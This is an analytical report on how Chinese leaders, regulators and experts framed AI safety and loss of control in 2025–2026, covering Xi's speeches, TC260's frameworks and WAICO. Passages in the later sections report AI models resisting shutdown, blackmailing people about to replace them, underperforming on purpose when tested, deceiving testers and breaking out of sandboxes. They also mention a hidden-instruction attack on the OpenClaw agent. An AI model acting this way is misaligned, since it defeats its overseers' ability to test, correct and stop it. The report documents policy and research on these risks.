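The word *anquan* in "safe, reliable and controllable" can mean either "safe" or "secure". In 2018 the phrase appeared alongside national security, but in 2025 Xi used it as the goal of monitoring a technology and responding when it goes wrong, which makes "safe" the more natural translation.

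Xi discussed risk and international cooperation in separate paragraphs, and did not mention either subject in the paragraph on the other. A Chinese expert could quote him in support of an early warning system at home or of international cooperation on AI, but had to combine the two passages to argue for an early warning system shared with other countries.

### What the readout left out

The readout does not mention language models, generative AI or general AI, and it does not name any danger. The leadership was nonetheless interested in the latest models. Concordia AI notes that four days later Xi visited a Shanghai start-up centre focused on large models, and DeepSeek's success probably helped prompt the session. An anonymous writer for ChinaTalk reports that one lecturer needed more than three months to prepare for a session in 2013, and that there can be up to three rehearsals. If organisers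 had begun in January, when DeepSeek became famous, they would have been ready in April.

On 15 April, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal. AI was the only technology he named in a passage on how technological change affects national security. He wrote that it could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power, and he accused advanced countries of trying to stop others from catching up.

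Zheng, the lecturer, works on computer vision and pattern recognition, and had rarely spoken in public about large models. According to ChinaTalk, Party officials choose lecturers who will deliver what Xi expects, so the choice of a specialist in an older branch of the field suggests that they wanted a broad survey. Three months later, Zheng gave a keynote speech at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, part of it on safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that he warned that AI was starting to improve itself and could go beyond what people can predict or control once it ran its own training. He had not spoken publicly about such risks before. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

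### How specialists interpreted the session

Scott Singer, in DigiChina's forum on the session, called Xi's words his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Singer thought the specific instructions meant regulation was imminent, and that they made CnAISDA, the new safety association, more credible. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI agreed that the word "unprecedented" was new and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a senior text. But they concluded that Xi had given more emphasis to China's existing position without changing it, and they doubted that his words would speed up standards bodies that already had detailed work plans.

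Wagner and Zhou's conclusion fits the text better. The 2018 readout also has about two sentences on risk, laws and ethics, at the end of a long paragraph on public services. The 2025 readout used a stronger adjective, gave the subject its own paragraph and added the three systems, but the amount of text hardly changed. Singer's prediction of imminent regulation also held up poorly, since by the end of the year Chinese regulators had issued guidance on extreme risks but no binding rule.

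Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed while the technology had changed so much. She pointed to the choice of lecturer and the lack of references to language models, AI agents and superintelligence. She is right about the missing terms, but their absence supports only a limited conclusion. Party leaders often speak of a technology in general terms, and Xi did not specify the "unprecedented risks", so an expert could apply the phrase to anything from fraud to loss of control. Toner also noticed how prominent the paragraph on international engagement was.

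Paul Triolo saw the session mainly as a response to American competition and summed it up as "game on for AI supremacy". Most of the readout supports his emphasis, and its headline begins with self-reliance. But "supremacy" is too strong for the Chinese word *youshi*, which CSIS translates as "advantage" and CSET as "superiority". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, was more exact about the competition Xi had in mind. She thought China expected to win by using AI across the economy, not by reaching general AI first.

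The specialists also disagreed about the phrase "international public good", which Singer traced to the Venice statement. The ChinaTalk writer thought this plausible but saw an important difference in meaning, because the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, while Xi applied the phrase to AI itself in a passage about spreading its benefits. The writer also pointed out that the scientists had said "global", while Xi said "international", which describes dealings between nations.

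The difference affects what experts can argue. The scientists' version supports joint safety research, but if AI itself is the public good, the natural policy is to export models, training and equipment to countries that lack them. Chinese diplomats spent most of the following months promoting that kind of help.

### The July action plan

Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC on 26 July. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) notes that Donald Trump had announced a low-regulation AI strategy only days earlier, which made it easy for Li to contrast China's approach with that of the US. Li called for a global consensus on how to balance development and safety and said humans should always control AI. The published summary of his speech differed little from that of his 2024 speech.

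The conference then issued a 13-point plan, which the foreign ministry published in English as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Its preamble repeats Xi's April phrases about unprecedented risks and an international public good. The tenth point, the most useful for advocates of cooperation on risk, calls on countries to assess risks, build testing systems, share information about safety threats and develop emergency responses. It also calls for more research on making AI systems interpretable and safe. In April Xi had discussed warning and response as tasks for Chinese officials, and three months later the plan presented them as tasks for all countries.

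Two other passages were useful to experts. The twelfth point proposes platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments, although it presents them as help for developing countries. The last point encourages think tanks to create international platforms where researchers, developers and officials can stay in touch. A Chinese institute that wanted to host Track II talks with foreigners could cite that sentence.

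The plan is weaker on extreme risks, however, than the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. It drops the Initiative's clause on human control, mentions only "controllability" and does not refer to loss of control or catastrophic harm. It makes the UN the main channel for governance and makes respect for national sovereignty a guiding principle. Its rank is also modest. Concordia AI points out that the conference, not the central government, issued it and that no ministry is responsible for carrying it out.

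Some experts simply endorsed the official wording. In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, an August column for Xinhua, the Tsinghua public policy scholar Liang Zheng described the plan as reflecting broad international consensus, although no government had yet agreed to carry it out.

### The proposed World AI Cooperation Organization

In his opening speech Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Geopolitechs (2025) counted as one of the conference's two main events. China tentatively planned to put the headquarters in Shanghai. Official media listed its aims as cooperating on innovation, narrowing the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinating governance better. At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited governments to help design the organisation.

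Ma told the UN in September that WAICO could complement the UN's own new bodies on AI. Xi himself promoted WAICO at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea around the start of November. According to Concordia AI, he wanted it to help countries work together on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The closing paragraph of the April readout lists the same three items in the same order. WAICO was therefore a way to carry out Xi's instruction on cooperation, but there was no such international body for his instruction on monitoring, warning and emergency response.

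The proposal also made it less clear who would speak for China on AI safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad. Scientists and policy scholars had built CnAISDA to talk to foreign safety institutes, while diplomats were designing WAICO for governments, especially those of developing countries. If the prediction was right, people such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan would lose influence over the agenda.

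That had not happened by the end of 2025. In July, CnAISDA ran WAIC's first plenary session on safety, where Yu Xiaohui, the head of the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT also presented a new version of the companies' safety commitments there, which added a seventh pledge, to take part in international dialogue on AI safety. But the drafters removed the earlier references to agents and robots and did not define the "frontier" risks that companies promised to prevent.

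In his opening remarks in April, Xi asked that AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, and the wording became a set phrase over the following months. Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, used it in July when he met Yao and the Canadian scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who was apparently visiting China for the first time. Xi repeated it at APEC. The phrase contains no reference to risk, and officials could use it to welcome a scientist who warned of human extinction without endorsing his warning.

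### Weapons and loss of control in Framework 2.0

On 15 September, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its acknowledgements include research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer found that it covers catastrophic risks in much more detail than the first version.

The framework warns of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Terrorists might obtain this knowledge from AI systems that look up documents while they answer. The framework recommends that developers keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. For AI that escapes human direction, it recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and a single control for stopping a system in extreme situations. A new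 appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first, whereas version 1.0 listed loss of control last.

The drafters also showed slightly more caution about open-source models, which Chinese leaders and diplomats had consistently supported. They acknowledged that defects in a widely shared model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can retrain such models for harmful purposes. They proposed only stronger assessment in response. Even so, experts worried about open release could now quote an official document on a subject where the Initiative's fourth point had made their case harder.

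Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote in an explainer that the framework brought existential risks into policy considerations. State media presented it less dramatically. In China Daily, Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) describes a move from a static list of risks to a method for managing AI throughout its life. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), written for European standards experts, likewise treats finer classification and grading of risks as the main change.

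Xi's April remarks probably did not produce any of this. The regulator's announcement, which Geopolitechs translates, attributes the new version to rapid changes in AI over the previous year and traces the first version to the 2023 Initiative. TC260's experts had also been writing about weapons and self-replicating AI since early 2024. At most, his phrase "unprecedented risks" made the passages on catastrophic risks easier to approve. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is addressed mainly to Chinese ministries and developers, because officials released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and a week later took a different initiative to the UN, on spreading the use of AI.

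### How officials put "emergency response" into practice

TC260's guideline on AI emergency response, published on 22 September, is the clearest follow-up to the April session. It covers three kinds of incident: harmful content, data leaks or corruption, and cyberattacks on AI systems. Under the guideline, companies grade each incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the service, business losses and harm to society. The highest level includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Companies should also form response teams, run drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, report serious incidents to regulators and, if necessary, suspend a service.

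Concordia AI observes that these procedures closely follow China's existing rules for cybersecurity incidents. The guideline briefly mentions cyberattacks that use AI, but not weapons or loss of control, although the same committee's experts had described both in a list of risks a week earlier. They told companies to prepare only for incidents that regulators already knew how to handle. A company that follows the guideline will still have staff and reporting channels that could be useful in a worse emergency.

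The legislature was more cautious still when it revised the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October. It added an article on AI in which the state promises to support research, data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. This put part of Xi's April list into law, but only as a statement of intent. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion and gives developers no new duties.

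Also in October, the Central Committee adopted its proposals for the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which rank well above a study session readout. Their passage on AI governance calls for better laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines, the same four items as in April, but omits the systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. Elsewhere, the proposals list AI among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national security capabilities. The proposals gave advocates of an AI law a stronger text to cite, but Xi's April remarks were still the better source on emergency preparedness.

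In November, a central government document finally named a specific AI danger. The State Council information office's white paper on arms control called the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* suggests that the office may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on the subject that China had hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog. The white paper's sections on biological and nuclear weapons do not mention AI.

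### What experts argued before and after April

Chinese experts were already making bold arguments before the Politburo met in April, so they did not need its readout to do so. In February, the international relations scholar Lu Chuanying of Tongji University wrote in a journal run by the People's Daily that existential risk from AI belonged on the national security agenda. On 3 April he told an audience at Alibaba that this risk was more critical than military ones, and that China and the United States could still work together on it. Researchers at a science ministry think tank recommended in late March that China lead the development of international standards against the misuse of AI in biology.

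In July, Yao, Xue and Fu Ying joined Hinton and other foreign scientists in Shanghai for the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety. They met to discuss AI systems that deceive people, according to IDAIS (2025). In the statement they signed, the Shanghai Consensus, they warned that some existing systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their makers' control, which earlier statements had treated mostly as a future danger. They asked developers to provide evidence of safety, governments to commit to red lines that others could verify, and funders to support research on AI that is safe by design.

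The new urgency came from recent tests of AI models, not from the Politburo. But Yao also tried to make the cause attractive to officials. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports him saying that Shanghai was well placed to become one of the world's main centres for AI safety governance. This gave the city government a reason to support the scientists even if it did not share their fears.

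The influence of the April session is easier to see in the wording of more specific proposals. During WAIC, two Tsinghua institutes joined Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups in holding a private workshop called "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI". In November, the expert report that Zeng Yi co-led for the World Internet Conference proposed cross-border early warning with shared testing tools, and emergency protocols under which countries would suspend dangerous experiments and stop the use of a model. These proposals extended two of the systems that Xi had requested for China across borders. The idea of emergency preparedness predates Xi's request, but his request made it much easier to present at a conference that the Cyberspace Administration of China organises.

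Experts close to the security establishment could also discuss loss of control, usually while criticising Washington. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warned in an interview of the global dangers of self-learning systems escaping control and of great powers misjudging each other without good ways to manage a crisis. She also accused the United States of waging a "tech war" to contain China. Her argument implies that the two governments need to talk, but she did not suggest that China needed to change anything.

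The experts were also using a term, loss of control (*shikong*), for which Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition in the context of AI. The glossary distinguished between a system that stops working according to its rules or people's wishes and one that people can no longer operate or manage. A faulty chatbot meets the first description, so an official could claim to be working on loss of control without considering anything like the scenarios in the Shanghai statement.

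Two international appeals that autumn went further than any official Chinese text. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. It extended an idea that Chinese scientists had helped develop in Oxford and Beijing, and relied on the UN, as Chinese policy recommended. A statement in October called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the Chinese signatories. A ban is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's equal right to develop AI or with Xi's wish for an advantage in the field. Their signatures suggest that the most prestigious scientists could still ignore the official terms when joining international appeals.

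### How much regulators listened

In its September article on the new framework, Geopolitechs wrote that scholars were still debating AI governance intensely while the government had become much more cautious, and that many academic discussions seemed to have little influence on policy.

The fate of the proposed AI law supports this view. A group of scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a third version of their model law in March 2025, adding protection for whistleblowers. Later that year, Zhou argued in an academic journal that the State Council should have legal power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival. In an article in *Science*, Zhou, other legal scholars, and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek recommended a more cautious approach to frontier models and cooperation between countries on extreme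 risks. But the legislature was in no hurry to pass a general AI law, and Zhou conceded that Chinese legal scholars did not agree on the need for one.

The view fits Framework 2.0 less well. Experts from universities and companies helped write it, and it includes several of the dangers that scientists had been warning about. Experts influenced which risks officials recognised but had little influence on what officials required companies to do. Which risks officials recognised also depended on which experts they consulted, and the engineers and standards specialists who worked with ministries were often less alarmed than Yao.

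CAICT explained its priorities in a 58-page report in November, ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over general AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered this risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, despite Yu's warning in July.

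CAICT focused on a danger it could measure. It tested 15 Chinese open-source coding models and rated two high risk and nine medium risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in about a third of attempts. An adviser who wanted a ministry to act on frontier AI would have had a more persuasive case with test results like these than with an appeal to prevent extinction.

In a second report, published in January 2026, CAICT wrote that governance around the world had moved from large-scale risks towards the practical risks that hold back industry. The report nevertheless described foreign tests in which models resisted shutdown or blackmailed the people about to replace them. It also told Chinese companies about the Shanghai Consensus and its call for red lines. It mentioned the October statement on superintelligence only as a warning of great potential risks and left out its call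 for a ban.

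## Xi's warnings about loss of control in 2026

On 30 January 2026, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, lectured the Politburo on "future industries", the Party's name for young technologies it expects to drive growth later. In his speech afterwards, Xi told officials to prepare for technology going out of control (*shikong*), but outsiders did not learn this until June. By July he was applying the term to AI itself in front of foreign guests in Shanghai.

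### A speech published four months late

Xinhua's readout of the January session referred to risk only in general terms. According to the translation in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi told officials to balance development and security, look for effective ways to regulate, and "guard against related risks". Most of the rest of the readout concerned industrial policy, such as tax rules, basic research and the leading role of companies.

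The Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, printed the speech in its 1 June issue, as the People's Daily reported. The speech's English title is *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026). In the *Qiushi* text, Xi calls for systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, all three of which he also called for on AI in April 2025. He wants officials to respond early to new kinds of risk, such as loss of control of technology (*jishu shikong*), breaches of ethics and misuse of data.

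Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, wrote in July that Xi had already "sounded the alarm" at the January session. This was not evident from the readout, but the *Qiushi* text supports her claim. The text does not prove that Xi spoke these exact words in January, because Party editors can revise a speech before they print it. That hardly matters to an expert looking for something to cite, since the words now appear under Xi's name in the Party's own journal.

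Four months is a short delay for a speech of this kind, which can take years to appear. It most likely appeared quickly because ministries needed its industrial policy for the new five-year plan, not because of its half-sentence on loss of control.

The phrase also covered much more than AI. A *Qiushi* commentator who explained the speech on 5 June gave AI, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces as examples. The commentator wanted regulators to draw precise "red lines" and guard against loss of control while leaving room for trial and error. Scientists had been asking for red lines on AI since 2023, but the commentator meant limits that Chinese regulators would set for Chinese industries. On international rules, the commentator mainly wanted China to have a bigger say.

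TC260's frameworks described loss of control before Xi used the phrase. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that version 2.0 added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the scenario. "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" became one of the framework's principles, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained it as protection against threats to human survival.

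Yu is a plausible link between these specialists and the Politburo, since his institute had assessed loss of control in its November 2025 report. Whether he raised it in his lecture is not public, and Xi could have heard about it from others, including Zheng Nanning, the 2025 lecturer. Standards experts were using the term "loss of control" well before Xi did.

### The five-year plan and the summer speeches

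The full outline of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 followed in March. In a September article in Guangming Daily, Gan Chunhui quotes its passage on future industries. The passage lists quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) and 6G as new sources of growth. AI appears there only as an industry to build. Gan adds that risk warning, ethics rules and industry standards should develop alongside the new technologies, a position closer to Xi's January speech.

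Premier Li Qiang was the first of China's leaders to apply the warning to AI in public that summer. According to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, he said at the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian in June that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. He also mentioned job disruption, security threats and ethical lapses.

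Xi spoke about AI safety at a national science and technology conference in July, a few days before WAIC. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, noticed that he discussed it more substantively than usual. Because the event was domestic, his remarks are harder to dismiss as diplomacy than what he said to foreign guests the following week.

### The Shanghai keynote

Xi opened WAIC on 17 July with his first keynote in the conference's nine years. The official English text is *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). Near the beginning, he asks four questions, starting with how people should get along with "thinking machines". He then makes four points, on innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance.

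In his second point, Xi asks countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He says they should have laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They should also prevent malicious use and ensure that AI is "always under human control". The 2023 Initiative also demanded human control, but the 2025 action plan dropped that demand. Xi raises "loss of control" at the end of the speech, saying that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall" it.

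In his Shanghai speech, Xi recommended warning systems to an international audience, not only to Chinese officials as in the April 2025 readout. His sentence on loss of control leads directly into one about guiding AI with "human wisdom and international consensus". A Chinese expert who wanted governments to build an early warning system together could now claim Xi's support without having to combine two passages.

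Other parts of the speech weaken the case for cooperation on risk. The table gives an assessment of how each clause affects that case.

| Clause in the keynote | What experts can use it for | Where it holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent and secondary risks | Research on faults inside models as well as their effects on society | Xi gives no examples |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Shared incident reports, hotlines and drills | Xi does not ask countries to share information |
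| AI always under human control | Tests of whether models deceive people or resist shutdown | Officials can take "control" to mean political control |
| Measures to forestall loss of control | Talks and joint research on that specific danger | Xi mentions no limit on what developers may build |
| Opposition to "overstretching" national security | Keeping scientific exchange out of security disputes | Aimed at American technology controls, which makes it awkward to support restrictions of any kind |
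| Open source and sharing | Letting outsiders inspect Chinese models | Weakens the case for holding back dangerous ones |
| An important role for the UN, and help for the Global South | Proposals that include developing countries | Small agreements among the leading AI powers fit poorly |

The clause on "overstretching", a complaint about Washington, is in the same paragraph as the warning about human control. Xi's practical offers were all about development. He promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries. He did not offer money or staff for safety testing.

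The official English version keeps the old ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". Xi's second question is how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions, but a bilingual edition, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), translates the same word as "safety". Later, the official version uses "safety and security", which probably translates *anquan* alone.

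### Twenty-nine countries found WAICO

The day before the keynote, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. No major Western democracy joined. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Serbia among the reported members.

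Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended the conference, describes two views of WAICO. Some people see a rival to the UN, meant to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on China before the UN can agree on anything binding. Others point out that WAICO's programme of training and access to computing power closely matches a fund that Guterres has proposed. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO will do.

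On either view, WAICO is an unpromising place to discuss loss of control. The UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva ten days earlier, received more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building capacity. WAICO's members are governments, mostly of countries that do not develop frontier models. A Chinese scientist who wants to compare dangerous-capability tests needs partners in the United States and Britain, and neither country is a member.

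### Does Xi mean alignment failure?

DigiChina asked five specialists about the conference, as it had after the 2025 study session. Arcesati called the keynote Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. But she doubted that Chinese leaders worry about alignment failure, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. A day before the speech, an essay in the Party's top theoretical journal had described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Arcesati thought the word "inherent" was the best hint that Xi was thinking of flaws in the models themselves.

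TC260's next framework, published two months later, gives that hint some support. It divides risks into inherent, application and secondary ones, and Xi's two adjectives match two of these categories. The inherent risks include models that training has not aligned well enough, and models that deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions, but also everyday faults such as badly labelled training data. AI that escapes human control altogether is listed as a secondary risk. The framework shows how Chinese regulators use these words, but it is weaker evidence of what Xi meant by them.

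Lu focused more on why the leadership's tone had changed. In her account, while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. As Chinese models neared the frontier, she said, a government that wanted to lead had to engage with dangers that worried other countries. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

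Her explanation works better for Xi than for the regulators. TC260 was already writing about self-replicating AI in early 2024, when Chinese developers were much further behind. But technical progress had made the danger easier to take seriously by the summer of 2026. Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with WAIC. Chinese officials could no longer treat escaping AI as a purely American problem after August, when the model got past a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times reports.

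Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thought the speech would lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. She also noted that Xi had reaffirmed support for open source despite doubts about how long Chinese companies could afford it and how safe it would remain. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, thought Beijing was using the speech to win friends in the developing world, where leaders worry more about being left out of the AI economy than about losing control of AI.

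Graylin came away from Shanghai the most sceptical. People close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Company laboratories treated it as compliance and paid almost no attention to loss of control. He concluded that foreign proposals on loss of control were unlikely to succeed in Beijing, and that proposals to counter criminals and terrorists who misuse AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. Several people he met did express support, unprompted, for an international standard for safety testing modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

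Graylin's account is compatible with Xi's speech, because a leader can endorse a concern that most of the officials and engineers below him have not yet acted on. Graylin's conversations took place the same week as the speech, too soon for it to have affected anyone's work. The regulators' behaviour before and after July is a better guide to the speech's effect.

### What the regulators were already doing

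Eleven days after the January session, CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, the set of tests it uses on Chinese models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the new version added a frontier safety category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT must have begun this work well before Xi spoke. But its first published results of 2026 were about AI agents that run on phones and other devices, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

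TC260 set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the first meeting, he asked members to anticipate frontier risks and explore how countries could recognise one another's test results. The appointment was a gain for Zhou, an advocate of cooperation, because it gave him a say in writing national standards. However, his vice-chairs include officials from the police ministry's research institute and the national computer emergency team, whose daily work is conventional security.

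OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer, probably did more than any speech to push regulators towards rules for agents. It spread rapidly through China early in 2026. The industry ministry warned of security flaws in February, and the emergency team warned in March that hidden instructions could trick the agent into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security issued a manual on "safe lobster farming", a play on the agent's name, and posts about it drew more than a million views on one social network.

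In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. The agencies asked developers to improve their ability to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report identified 11 threats, mostly practical ones such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but also recommended limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

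"Loss of control" had by now acquired a narrow technical meaning, in which an agent does something its user did not authorise. This made the term easier for ministries to use, but it also meant that officials could work on loss of control without thinking about human survival.

At WAIC, the CAC presented an initiative on the global governance of agents. Costigan points out that one section is about "respecting diverse governance models", so the agency was inviting other countries to discuss agents without asking them to adopt common rules. By 10 September, Concordia AI was reporting that the CAC had warned about both loss of control and the dangers of combining AI with biology. The warning was now coming from the regulator itself as well as from the standards experts who work under it.

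### Framework 3.0

TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) traces version 3.0, like its predecessors, to the 2023 Initiative, and names a CAC research academy and a CAC data centre among the drafters.

The text itself, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), leans heavily on the Shanghai keynote. The preface promises to look for answers to Xi's four questions. One principle repeats his list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word, and ends with his demand that AI always remain under human control.Such repetition is expected, so the passages with no counterpart in the speech are more informative:

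- The preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control how fast and in what direction it develops.
- A text box describes models that refused to shut down, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of an isolated environment and entered real systems outside it.
- The opening principles call for research on "consensus guidelines" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

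Zheng Nanning warned of self-improving AI at WAIC in 2025, and Chinese and foreign experts discussed it again at Concordia AI's forum there in 2026. The reported incidents that the box draws on probably include the intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents that the model-sharing company Hugging Face investigated in July. The box's content therefore comes from the experts and the incidents, and the wording around it comes from Xi's speech.

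The line on consensus guidelines may be the most useful one for advocates of cooperation, because it sets a common approach to catastrophic risk as a goal. But the same sentence calls innovation the "first priority". The framework also directs cooperation towards WAICO, which it describes as an authoritative and open platform. That passage does not mention CnAISDA, which fits the earlier prediction that diplomats would take over from the scientists who founded the association.

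In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data centre said that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak model safeguards. Li Yangchun of the CAC's research academy described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators do spot checks. Schaefer had predicted more testing of this kind, but the framework, like earlier versions, does not require it.

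The timing suggests that fear of American AI was another motive for the framework. A day before its release, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The framework has a new section on automated cyberattacks and repeats the complaint that certain countries cut off supplies of chips and software. Fear of American AI and fear of uncontrolled AI both support some of the same precautions at home, but they are very different reasons for talking to Americans.

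### Export controls on Chinese models

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban the export of 14 of these and restrict the other 26. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve the military, core government work or critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology. Foreigners could still use a model that runs on Chinese servers.

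Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the ministries justified the controls by citing the danger of "misuse and abuse". That resembles Xi's call in July to prevent abuse and malicious use. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times gave a different reason, to stop core technologies from leaving the country. The draft's design fits the analysts' explanation better. The ministries left remote access open, which is enough for a criminal to misuse a model, but a competitor needs the model itself to copy its technology.

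Arcesati had wondered in July whether the controls then under discussion came from worry about alignment or about leaks of know-how, and the draft suggests it was mostly leaks. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the keynote's clauses on open source and on overstretching national security. Concordia AI concluded that the draft would not end the release of open models, and Global Times insisted that companies could still export restricted technologies if they complied with the rules. For experts, the practical worry is joint testing. If the draft takes effect, a Chinese laboratory might need a licence to send an unreleased model to a foreign safety institute, even though Xi has asked for cooperation.

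### Draft laws and safety research

In the spring, the two groups of scholars who had long been drafting an AI law both turned to extreme risks. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined ten changes for a fourth version of its model law. One would require developers of the largest models to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by "technical loss of control" or failures that spread from one system to another. The group at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote that the risks of more capable AI were changing from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and wanted rules on who is accountable for them.

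The scholars took monitoring, warning and emergency response from Xi's April 2025 remarks. They did not rely on him for loss of control, which they wrote about before *Qiushi* published his January speech. Xi's later words improved the standing of their proposal more than its content.

Xi's support for open source does not help a proposal by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University. They argued that open models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could change this quickly. They want a permanent centre to assess these models and sort them by ability and by how widely they could spread. Because they propose assessment first and controls only for the most dangerous models, they can still claim to be protecting open source.

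The government moved a little closer to legislation, though it is still a long way from a bill. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. By October Concordia AI was reporting on new expert drafts.

Safety research grew faster than regulation. Concordia AI, which published its 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China in July, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Xi's public warnings cannot explain this increase of more than half in ten months, because both counts predate them. EconoTimes adds that most of the research groups are at universities, and that donation figures do not show how much money reaches independent researchers.

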